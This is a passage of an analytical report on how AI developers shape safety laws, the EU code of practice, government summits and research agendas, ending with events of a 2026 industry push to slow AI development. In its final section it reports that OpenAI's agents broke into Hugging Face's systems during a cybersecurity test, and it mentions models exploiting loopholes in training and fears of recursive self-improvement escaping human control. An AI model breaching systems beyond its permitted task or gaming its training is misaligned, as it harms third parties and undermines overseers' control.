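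Anthropic has since published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note. A company that keeps two documents can promise more in the voluntary one without risking a fine if it falls short. But the state may then be unable to enforce the more ambitious promises.

### New York rewrites its law

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December under an agreement to amend it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Last-minute negotiations replaced much of the bill with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The table compares SB 53 with the bill legislators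 first passed, from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and with the amended law, from the Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
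| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The release ban was the most important loss. The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. The original bill would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of serious harm, but the amended law requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result. However, the amended law has a stricter definition of a catastrophe, which now starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100.

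New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay for its work, and the office can write further rules. The two states' framework requirements are nearly the same, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A regulator could treat this difference in wording as significant.

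New York's findings repeat California's sentence about industry best practice almost word for word. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Once California had turned company practice into a statute, other states could copy the statute without consulting the companies' documents.

It is harder to say who got the release ban removed. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the New York law when Hochul signed it, and any company that operates in both states saves money if the rules match. But the published versions show only that the clause was removed. Without a record of who objected and how Hochul responded, there is no proof that any developer forced its removal.

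How New York enforces the RAISE Act may matter as much as the law's wording. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models that companies develop or operate in the state, wherever those companies are based. The state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks. If the centre's staff can tell a serious threshold from a lenient one, developers will find it harder to satisfy the law with vague documents.

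Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the other two laws but adds independent safety audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that Newsom vetoed had also included outside audits. Anthropic already has a third party check each year whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, so Illinois may have made one company's practice a legal requirement. But audits are so common in other industries that legislators didn't need an AI company to suggest them.

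State legislators have also acted on dependence on chatbots, a risk that company frameworks leave out. New York began enforcing a law in 2025 that requires operators of AI companions to remind users regularly that they are talking to a machine. In October 2026 Hochul signed another, which restricts emotionally manipulative chatbot responses to minors. Lawmakers addressed this risk in separate laws, however, and the frontier safety laws kept the companies' list of dangers.

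### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union passed a law first and then worked out how companies should comply with it. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". The Act describes these duties only in general terms, so in July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice that companies could sign and follow to show that they complied. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

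A panel of 13 independent experts drafted the code, according to the World Internet Conference (2025). In March 2025 the experts issued the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which contained 16 commitments for the most advanced models. The experts had strengthened the reporting commitments instead of including numerical performance indicators, and they told interested parties not to expect any indicators in the final version. Signatories would therefore have to describe their methods thoroughly without having to reach a set score.

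Developers seem to have had better access to the last stage of drafting than elected politicians did. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, members of the European Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes. The members thought the code narrowed the scope of the Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, objected that the same text went beyond the Act. Early access gave developers a chance to influence the code, but the members did not identify in their complaint any clause that developers had changed.

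Under the safety chapter, signatories' central duty is to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", according to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for several sets of rules, including the European ones, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The words "state-of-the-art" make the European version potentially more demanding than the American ones. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to use at least the best current methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. If two developers found a much better way to test whether a model can help make a weapon, a third developer could keep its old test under California's law, provided its framework allowed it. Under the code, it would probably have to adopt the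 better test or show that the old one was enough. This gives legal backing to the race to the top, because a leader's improvement can become its competitors' obligation. The effect depends on whether regulators are willing to decide which methods are best.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first signatories.

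| Developer | Position on the code |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere | Signed |
| Google | Signed, with public reservations about the AI Act |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused |

Anthropic said the code matched its values of transparency, safety and accountability, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's list of signatories includes no leading Chinese developer.

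xAI's choice is surprising for a company with an F in the Future of Life Institute's index. It accepted the safety chapter and rejected the ones on transparency and copyright, calling the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" in a statement that The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes. It must now show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on those subjects. For xAI, at least, safety was the easiest part of the code to accept. That may mean that it takes safety more seriously than its grade suggests, or that it expected the chapter to cost it little.

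Mistral's case shows how law can strengthen a pledge. The company promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, but METR's list still showed it without one after the deadline, despite Anthropic's example. By signing the code, Mistral has again committed to adopting a framework, and a regulator can now ask for it.

### Lobbying and election money

Industry has far more lobbyists than its critics do. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) collects figures for 2023. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States more than doubled that year, and industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, AI companies and their associations accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI.

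Companies sometimes lobby through trade associations. Several people whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described these associations as important lobbyists, and one said that they generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two said that the largest corporations may have more control over an association's position. A developer can stay silent on a bill, or even praise it, while an association it helps to fund tries to defeat it. The eight associations that opposed SB 53 may have spoken for some developers, but the Senate's list does not show which developers.

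Developers and their investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules over a variety of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own political committees for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's initial commitments were about five times Anthropic's donation, but these early figures are far from a full account of the money in the 2026 campaigns.

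Anthropic's gift came after SB 53 had become law and after Hochul had agreed on the changes to the RAISE Act, so it can't have produced either. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state Assembly, but the group failed to stop the law. Hochul signed it a month later, on condition of amendments that made it considerably weaker. Nothing public shows that the group's money caused those amendments.

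Election spending may do more to keep bills from being introduced than to defeat them. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views and oppose others. According to one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A legislator who expects a well-funded opponent may decide to write a bill on another subject. As with the mayor of New Haven, a count of laws passed and defeated would miss this influence.

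### What counts as regulatory capture

Wei and colleagues count a policy as "captured" only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through particular channels. Critics often use the word more loosely, for any law that a company supports. Under the stricter definition, a law that companies helped to write is not captured if it serves the public interest.

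The researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The study concerns American policy, but three of the interviews were with people at European think tanks and one was with a British expert. The others included current and former congressional staff, academics and advocates. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

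Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy (mainly lobbying) in 13, and academic capture in 10. Academic capture means influencing policy through researchers, for example by funding a laboratory that then studies the questions its sponsor prefers. Nine interviews covered companies' control over information, such as details of how they train their models.

The experts gave examples of agenda-setting that are directly relevant to the new laws. One said voluntary announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, and the researchers cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments as examples. Another described companies steering a debate towards technical details, where they know the most and civil society groups have little to contribute. The researchers add that self-regulation can often be beneficial, so agenda-setting is not always harmful.

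Most of the experts interviewed did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. Most feared weak rules or none, whereas in the classic theory of capture, established companies want strict rules that keep newcomers out. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition.

Expert opinion of this kind can help identify where influence might occur, because much of it happens in private meetings and at dinners that leave no record, but it cannot measure how strong that influence is. People in 15 interviews thought agenda-setting important, though that number may be high partly because the term was in the table in front of them. The researchers also chose their interviewees through lists, searches and referrals, so the proportions do not represent all experts. The interviews took place before SB 53, the RAISE Act or the final European code existed. Judging whether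 any of these laws is a case of capture requires examining the history of that law.

### A careful company backs a law it already meets

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 invites suspicion because the bill imposes a duty that the company had already fulfilled for two years. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices made law because this saves them further investment and forces competitors to meet the same standard.

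Anthropic can reply that SB 53 gives it little advantage. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the framework duty, so the law does not keep start-ups out. Anthropic's main competitors had published frameworks too. An economist in the interview study thought that talk of regulatory barriers made no sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars, since that cost was the real barrier.

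A better version of the charge is that legislators who accept current practice as sufficient may feel less need to demand more, which benefits every developer. SB 53's sponsors promoted the bill by calling its demands on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That is a good way to win votes, but it implies that a law meant to change behaviour would change little.

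Anthropic came to favour SB 1047, a bill that went well beyond a duty to publish by requiring outside audits and limiting dangerous releases. But it had first obtained changes that softened the bill, and it never fully endorsed the final version.

To meet the definition of capture, SB 53 must also be worse for the public than what would otherwise have happened. Newsom had just vetoed a stronger bill, so the likely alternative in 2025 was no state law. Compared with that, enforceable promises and protected whistleblowers look like a gain. There is good evidence that company practice set the agenda for SB 53, but little evidence that this amounted to capture.

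### A large company resists new rules

Meta, the clearest case on the other side, refused to sign the European code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Critics believe a company with Meta's money that rejects even a voluntary code is trying to avoid oversight altogether, the outcome most of the interviewed experts feared.

Meta can answer that it refused the code openly and that every company has the right to refuse a voluntary code. It also still has to meet its duties under the Act, and has avoided only one way of showing that it complies. This answer succeeds under the two-part definition, which does not count unsuccessful opposition as capture, whatever the motive. The Commission adopted the code without Meta, and nobody has shown that the refusal weakened it.

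The large companies' influence is harder to judge in the case of SB 1047. The bill would have required audits and banned dangerous releases. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, Newsom vetoed it, and the law that followed contained neither measure. This meets most of the test for a company veto, but there is no sign that the companies' objections made the difference. Newsom gave his own reasons, and academics and members of Congress had also urged him to reject the bill.

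If the companies' objections did persuade him, the larger developers had more influence than Anthropic over the limits of California's law. Anthropic and METR had supplied the idea of a framework with thresholds and safeguards, which the law kept. In that case, the law's opponents would be the reason the state could not stop a company from releasing a model.

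## Summits, research conferences and publications

Legislators and people who draft pledges usually work on subjects that others have already made familiar. In AI safety, subjects became familiar in large part through government summits and research papers. A company that takes part in a summit can argue over a draft before the public sees it, and a company that speaks there can choose which risk the audience hears about first. Sponsors help decide which events and research projects go ahead. A published paper can supply a definition or a test that other researchers adopt because it is already available. These are only opportunities for influence, and a company can attend every meeting without changing anyone's mind.

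### Who was at Bletchley Park

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, expected about 100 attendees, split roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Companies and industry bodies made up 40 of the entries on the guest list, a third of the total, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reports that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

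The guest list was fairly broad. It included critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, and groups that worry mainly about catastrophes, such as the Centre for AI Safety. The Chinese government attended, as did Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The second day was more selective. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten company entries as participants in a session on testing next-generation models. They agreed to work together on testing models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. The statement names no Chinese participant, and no university or civil-society group, so the companies were the only named participants from outside government.

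| Meeting | Companies and industry bodies | Academia and civil society | Governments, including hosts | International organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, full list | 40 | 46 | 28 | 7 |
| Bletchley Park, session on testing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 3 |

These figures count organisations, not people, and both Bletchley rows count Google and Google DeepMind separately.

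For the session on testing, the hosts seem to have chosen companies that were building very capable models or might soon do so. A record of careful practice was not required, since xAI took part alongside Anthropic and OpenAI when it was only months old and had no safety framework.

The developers may also have influenced the summit's vocabulary. Its subject was "frontier AI", and developers had founded the Frontier Model Forum a few months earlier. But academics and policy researchers were also using the word "frontier" by then, so this is only weak evidence of the developers' influence.

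### From safety to adoption

According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, used the same invitation list as the first, and China was again invited only to the ministers' meeting. But the British government's list of participants is much shorter for Seoul than for Bletchley. Academia and civil society's share of the entries fell from 38% to 18%, while industry's rose only from 33% to 36%. AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for AI Safety were no longer listed.

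The fall doesn't prove that anyone shut these groups out. If CSIS is right about the invitations, many of them could have come but did not, perhaps because of the cost. The list may also be incomplete, since *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) counts 28 participating countries at Seoul, the same as at Bletchley. Companies could also join the summit's main agreement, the Seoul commitments, without being on the list, as Zhipu did.

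At the Seoul summit, ministers agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone acquire a chemical weapon or evades human oversight. But the agenda had begun to widen beyond safety, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that the ministers also stressed innovation and inclusivity ahead of the next summit, in France. China did not sign the Seoul declaration, which put those aims beside safety, although it had signed at Bletchley and would sign again in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

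The French hosts dropped the word "safety" from the title of the Paris summit in February 2025, as USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) notes. Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption* describes the approach as "pro AI adoption", with commercial opportunities for companies that build AI or its infrastructure. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* advertised a Business Day at Station F, a start-up campus, among more than 100 side events.

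The Paris summit had participants from over 100 countries and was too large and scattered to compare with the earlier summits by counting places. Large companies had access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Brad Smith all attended. Civil-society groups found it extremely difficult to get in, according to DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), even though the hosts had promised to include them. Sixty countries signed the final declaration, as New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) reports, but the United States and Britain did not.

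India, which had co-hosted in Paris, called its own summit in 2026 the AI Impact Summit, so "safety" did not return to the title.

### Did hosts or developers change the subject?

Many of the same companies attended the summits when the subject was safety and when it was adoption, so the presence of developers does little to explain the shift. The host, however, changed each time. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* says that hosts have typically decided who takes part. Hosts also chose the title and the programme.

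Each host had its own reasons for its summit's focus. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the British government said that Bletchley had established the country as "a global leader on AI safety". France had Europe's leading developer, Mistral, and around 590 AI start-ups, which had raised about €3 billion in 2022. The French government had those companies to promote, so it would naturally prefer a summit about investment.

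A host government can also help its companies without being asked. French officials knew what would help Mistral, much as the mayor of New Haven knew what the citizens' commission would oppose. If that knowledge shaped the programme, Mistral had some influence over the summit even if it never requested anything. But there is no public record of a developer asking France to drop "safety", and officials who only wanted jobs and tax revenue would have made the same choice.

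DFRLab also reports that governments alone wrote the Paris communiqué. If so, developers had no direct part in drafting it, though they could still have lobbied those governments.

Developers had their greatest influence over summit content at Seoul, where the commitments drew on existing company frameworks. Governments then controlled how much attention those frameworks received. By the time the new frameworks were due, at the Paris summit, the hosts had moved on to other subjects.

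### The King's meetings and the Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. Stan (2026), in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*, put the number at about 30 and reported that a royal official had said the King would listen rather than give his views. But the King opened the meeting by warning of the "existential dangers" of AI in the wrong hands, according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026).

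The guests included Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, OpenAI's chief financial officer Sarah Friar, representatives of Anthropic, a British minister and the Vatican's AI adviser. Buckingham Palace confirmed that China was represented but gave no details.

The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that arranges policy discussions, then ran further confidential talks that produced the ten Dumfries House Principles. The King launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and prudence at the frontier as common sense, according to ABP Live's *Britain’s King Charles celebrates new set of ‘Humane Principles for AI’*. They therefore include both safety and economic opportunity, which had competed for attention at the government summits. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains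 that the text is not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch, according to The National. Anthropic sent its regional policy leader. In September it had sent its head of global affairs. Hassabis was the most prominent supporter from the industry, although he had given up running Google's AI work in August. Press accounts of the launch do not name Meta or xAI, but they mention other, unidentified technology companies.

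Supporting the principles commits a developer to very little. One principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A developer could accept this and still argue that, in any particular case, nearly all the responsibility belonged to the business using its model. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether someone insisted on "proportionate" or every participant was happy with it from the start, so they cannot apply the veto test.

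The King's own influence is easier to see. The principles say that AI must serve the environment as well as human beings, and companies' safety frameworks don't usually cover the environment. He has long promoted sustainability principles for business, and he suggested that this text might become a "Machina Carta" alongside them. Powell calls this kind of influence convening, and here it came from someone who doesn't develop AI.

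### What counting citations shows

Research papers leave a better record of influence than private meetings because they cite the work they use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses citations to compare five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Berkeley.

"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" draws on 9,439 papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, a public database of research, and the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories.

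Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited the company with half of the paper and half of the paper's citations. The table covers all generative AI research, not only safety research.

| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
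| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| Five companies together | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| Six universities together | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

On average, other researchers cited a company's paper about three and a half times as often as a university's. Even after allowing for subject, Strauss and colleagues found that a company's paper could have around a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university's.

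Google DeepMind received well over half of the companies' citations. But in safety and reliability research, Anthropic and OpenAI received more citations than Google DeepMind, and each of the three received far more than any of the universities. Anthropic had published about a sixteenth as many papers as Google DeepMind and was still much smaller than it became in 2026. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can influence safety research without being among the largest, though Anthropic already had frontier models to study.

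### Why citations are an imperfect measure

A citation shows that a researcher mentioned a paper, perhaps to criticise it, but not that another developer changed a test or delayed a product because of it. Companies' papers may also attract attention because millions of people use the products they describe. As Strauss and colleagues acknowledge, academics often establish the basic ideas that companies later refine, so a company can be cited for developing someone else's idea.

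A single paper can also change the totals substantially. The data seem to omit OpenAI's best-known paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters. The study probably undercounts Meta too, because the researchers did not search its website by hand.

Citations can't measure research that a company keeps private. The number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding results for competitive reasons. A company that stops publishing loses some influence over researchers but may gain some over competitors, who can no longer check its claims.

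### Which topics the companies favour

The companies' safety research concentrates on alignment and on testing, mostly before release. Research on bias in generative AI now comes almost entirely from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses, such as medicine and finance, and to problems such as misinformation and persuasion. Only about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' contained any of them.

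Companies covered misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate, in 8 papers compared with the universities' 53. They covered accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors, at about twice the universities' rate, in 24 papers compared with 28. This fits a commercial explanation, since customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Only six company papers dealt with behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. Chalkidis and Søgaard found the same gap using a different search.

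Strauss and colleagues think companies avoid studying harms that could damage sales or lead to lawsuits. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because universities don't have chatbot sales to protect and their figure was only two percentage points higher. Academics may neglect these subjects because they lack the data, or because they have accepted the companies' view of what matters. The second would be an example of Lukes's third kind of power, but the numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish it from the first.

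### Company money in academic research

Companies fund a modest share of the research at leading conferences. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for funding sources in the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten such conferences, including ICML and ICLR, two of the main ones on machine learning. Companies had funded 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, and public or non-profit bodies had funded 51%. The companies' share rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

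These figures are minimums, because a paper by a company's own staff may not acknowledge the company's funding. The database also did not include NeurIPS, another of the main conferences. The figures end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they describe the field before the companies' spending on AI grew to its present size.

Company-funded papers were disproportionately influential. About 12% of them were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. They also cited one another slightly more than papers with other funding did. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies are increasingly publishing through their own channels instead, which could reduce their funding for conferences that rely on it. A sponsor that is hard to replace has some power over an event even if it never comments on the programme.

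Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study which found that 59% of papers on ethical and social questions in leading AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Such ties give companies an opportunity to influence research, but the figure does not show that they used it, since a tie may be an old grant with no conditions.

There is also evidence that working with a company changes research less than critics fear. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) examined 20,549 papers from two other conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. About 9% had authors from both a university and a company. Academics led most of these joint papers, and their content did not differ significantly from that of the other papers. Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia had 612 joint papers and Alibaba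 had 544, while Google had only 57. Alibaba has no published safety framework, so working widely with academics evidently doesn't make a company a leader on safety.

Chalkidis and Søgaard are more pessimistic, arguing that industry has captured academic research because companies have the computing power and hire away the talent, leaving academics to examine or improve the companies' products. As those products spread, the number of AI safety papers at four groups of leading conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025.

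But their own counts only partly support the argument. False information, discrimination and hate speech were still the main safety topics at those conferences in 2025, well ahead of misuse by criminals or terrorists. If academics simply followed the companies, research on bias should have faded in universities as it did in company laboratories.

### Whose ideas other developers use

Developers borrow more from each other's research than from each other's promises. An earlier survey by Chalkidis, which Chalkidis and Søgaard summarise, found that the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all align their models to be helpful, harmless and truthful. That scheme comes from a paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. Another group might have chosen fairness or obedience, so the shared choice is good evidence of copying. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies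 may already have shared some of the thinking behind the scheme. Developers also gave up little by adopting it, because they all want to sell helpful models.

OpenAI's paper on human feedback had a more practical effect. It describes a method in which people compare a model's answers, and the model is then trained towards the kind they prefer. The method has become a research field of its own. Navaie made it one of the four branches of alignment research from which he drew his sample, and took four of his ten pilot papers from it. Researchers adopted the method partly because it makes products better, so its spread is little evidence of whether they would follow OpenAI in a safety measure that made products worse.

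Laura Weidinger and her colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted the dangers of language models into six areas, and researchers at MIT later expanded the list to seven. One of the original six was harm from the way people interact with AI. Although that subject had been on this widely used list for years, Strauss and colleagues found that the companies published little about it.

### A network outside the companies

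The idea of alignment as a separate field is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. Navaie traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work from 2011 and 2014. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark developed it in 2015, as did Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and his colleagues in 2016. A small group of philosophers and academics was therefore working on alignment before the companies that now dominate the citations.

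Strauss and colleagues argue that this group's outlook still shapes research. Its members worried about unlikely but catastrophic events and saw the model itself as the source of danger, because a sufficiently capable one might act on its own. This outlook spread through the companies and then through university centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. It would explain why researchers in both places concentrate more on testing and correcting models than on how people use them.

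Strauss and colleagues disapprove of this emphasis and call it an ideology, which makes the influence sound less reasoned than it may be. A researcher can read Bostrom, find the argument convincing and change research topic without anyone exercising power over them. In either case, the ideas moved into the companies from outside, often along with the people who held them.

Organisations outside the companies are still part of that network. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the field, collected safety papers using a list that includes Anthropic, Google and Meta as well as non-profits such as METR, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some organisations in the network also attended the Bletchley summit, including the Centre for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has paid for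 much safety research. A place on a list is weak evidence of influence, but METR's role in safety frameworks shows that at least one of these organisations has changed what developers do.

### Who can study the newest models

Outside funding can support independent research, but it does not give researchers access to models or data. Foundations funded the work of Strauss and colleagues, who could criticise the companies freely but could not see how people use the products. Developers hold the conversation logs, accident reports and internal test results. When they work with academics, the agreement often requires the company's approval before publication. The company can therefore block findings, and outsiders will rarely learn that it has done so.

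Developers can reply that nobody else can study the newest models. A university cannot afford to train one, and an unreleased model may be too dangerous to share. Anthropic argued in 2023 that research on older models could miss some problems. Some of the companies' work has also been useful to others, such as Anthropic's published studies of flattery and of models that exploit loopholes in their training.

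This reply is convincing for unreleased models but not for products already on sale. A researcher studying whether next year's model can hack into a bank needs the model itself, with all the risks of theft and misuse. But one studying whether lonely people come to depend on a chatbot that has been available for a year needs conversation records without the users' names, which the developer could provide without revealing anything about its next model. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy, but it covers people who use the company's own app and not those who reach Claude through another business's software.

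Limited access also makes published claims hard to check. In Navaie's pilot, nine of the ten alignment papers discussed their limitations properly, but only one met his standard for openness. Discussing limitations is less useful when outsiders cannot check the results.

Strauss and colleagues propose graded access to developers' data, modelled partly on financial regulation. Academics with verified identities would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, developers would get some legal protection, much as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions in good faith. Without that protection, the records a company shared might be used to sue it. Navaie suggests a similar system for research results, with four levels of disclosure to account for trade secrets and findings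 that could help an attacker.

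## The calls for a slowdown in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and two of his main competitors publicly agreed. The same day, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give some outside researchers the kind of inside access that academics usually lack, and they did so that autumn. Anthropic's concern for safety seems to have helped set this agenda, but earlier events may have too. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems two months before, and more than a thousand employees of the leading developers had since signed a letter about slowing down.

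### From the break-in to the essay

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic publishes research arguing that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; OpenAI pauses model training |
| 21 July to 11 August | Two outside researchers review OpenAI's monitoring system from inside the company |
| 28 July | Employees of the leading developers publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
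| By 1 September | Anthropic discloses that it also paused some training |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory safety rules |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; Altman and Musk endorse it |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR staff have access to its internal systems |
| 10 November | Australia announces mandatory protections |
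| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four assessors |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

While taking a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported both remarks on 30 July, more than six weeks before Amodei's essay.

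### What the employees asked for

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures.

The signatories warned that developers might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. This process, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Each company was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so the employees asked the American government to back international work on technical tools and governance to control the speed of automated AI research.

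The letter's signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter played down the danger, since it said only that a good outcome was "not guaranteed". Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language in places, but thought the careful wording had won over people who would never have signed a call for a pause.

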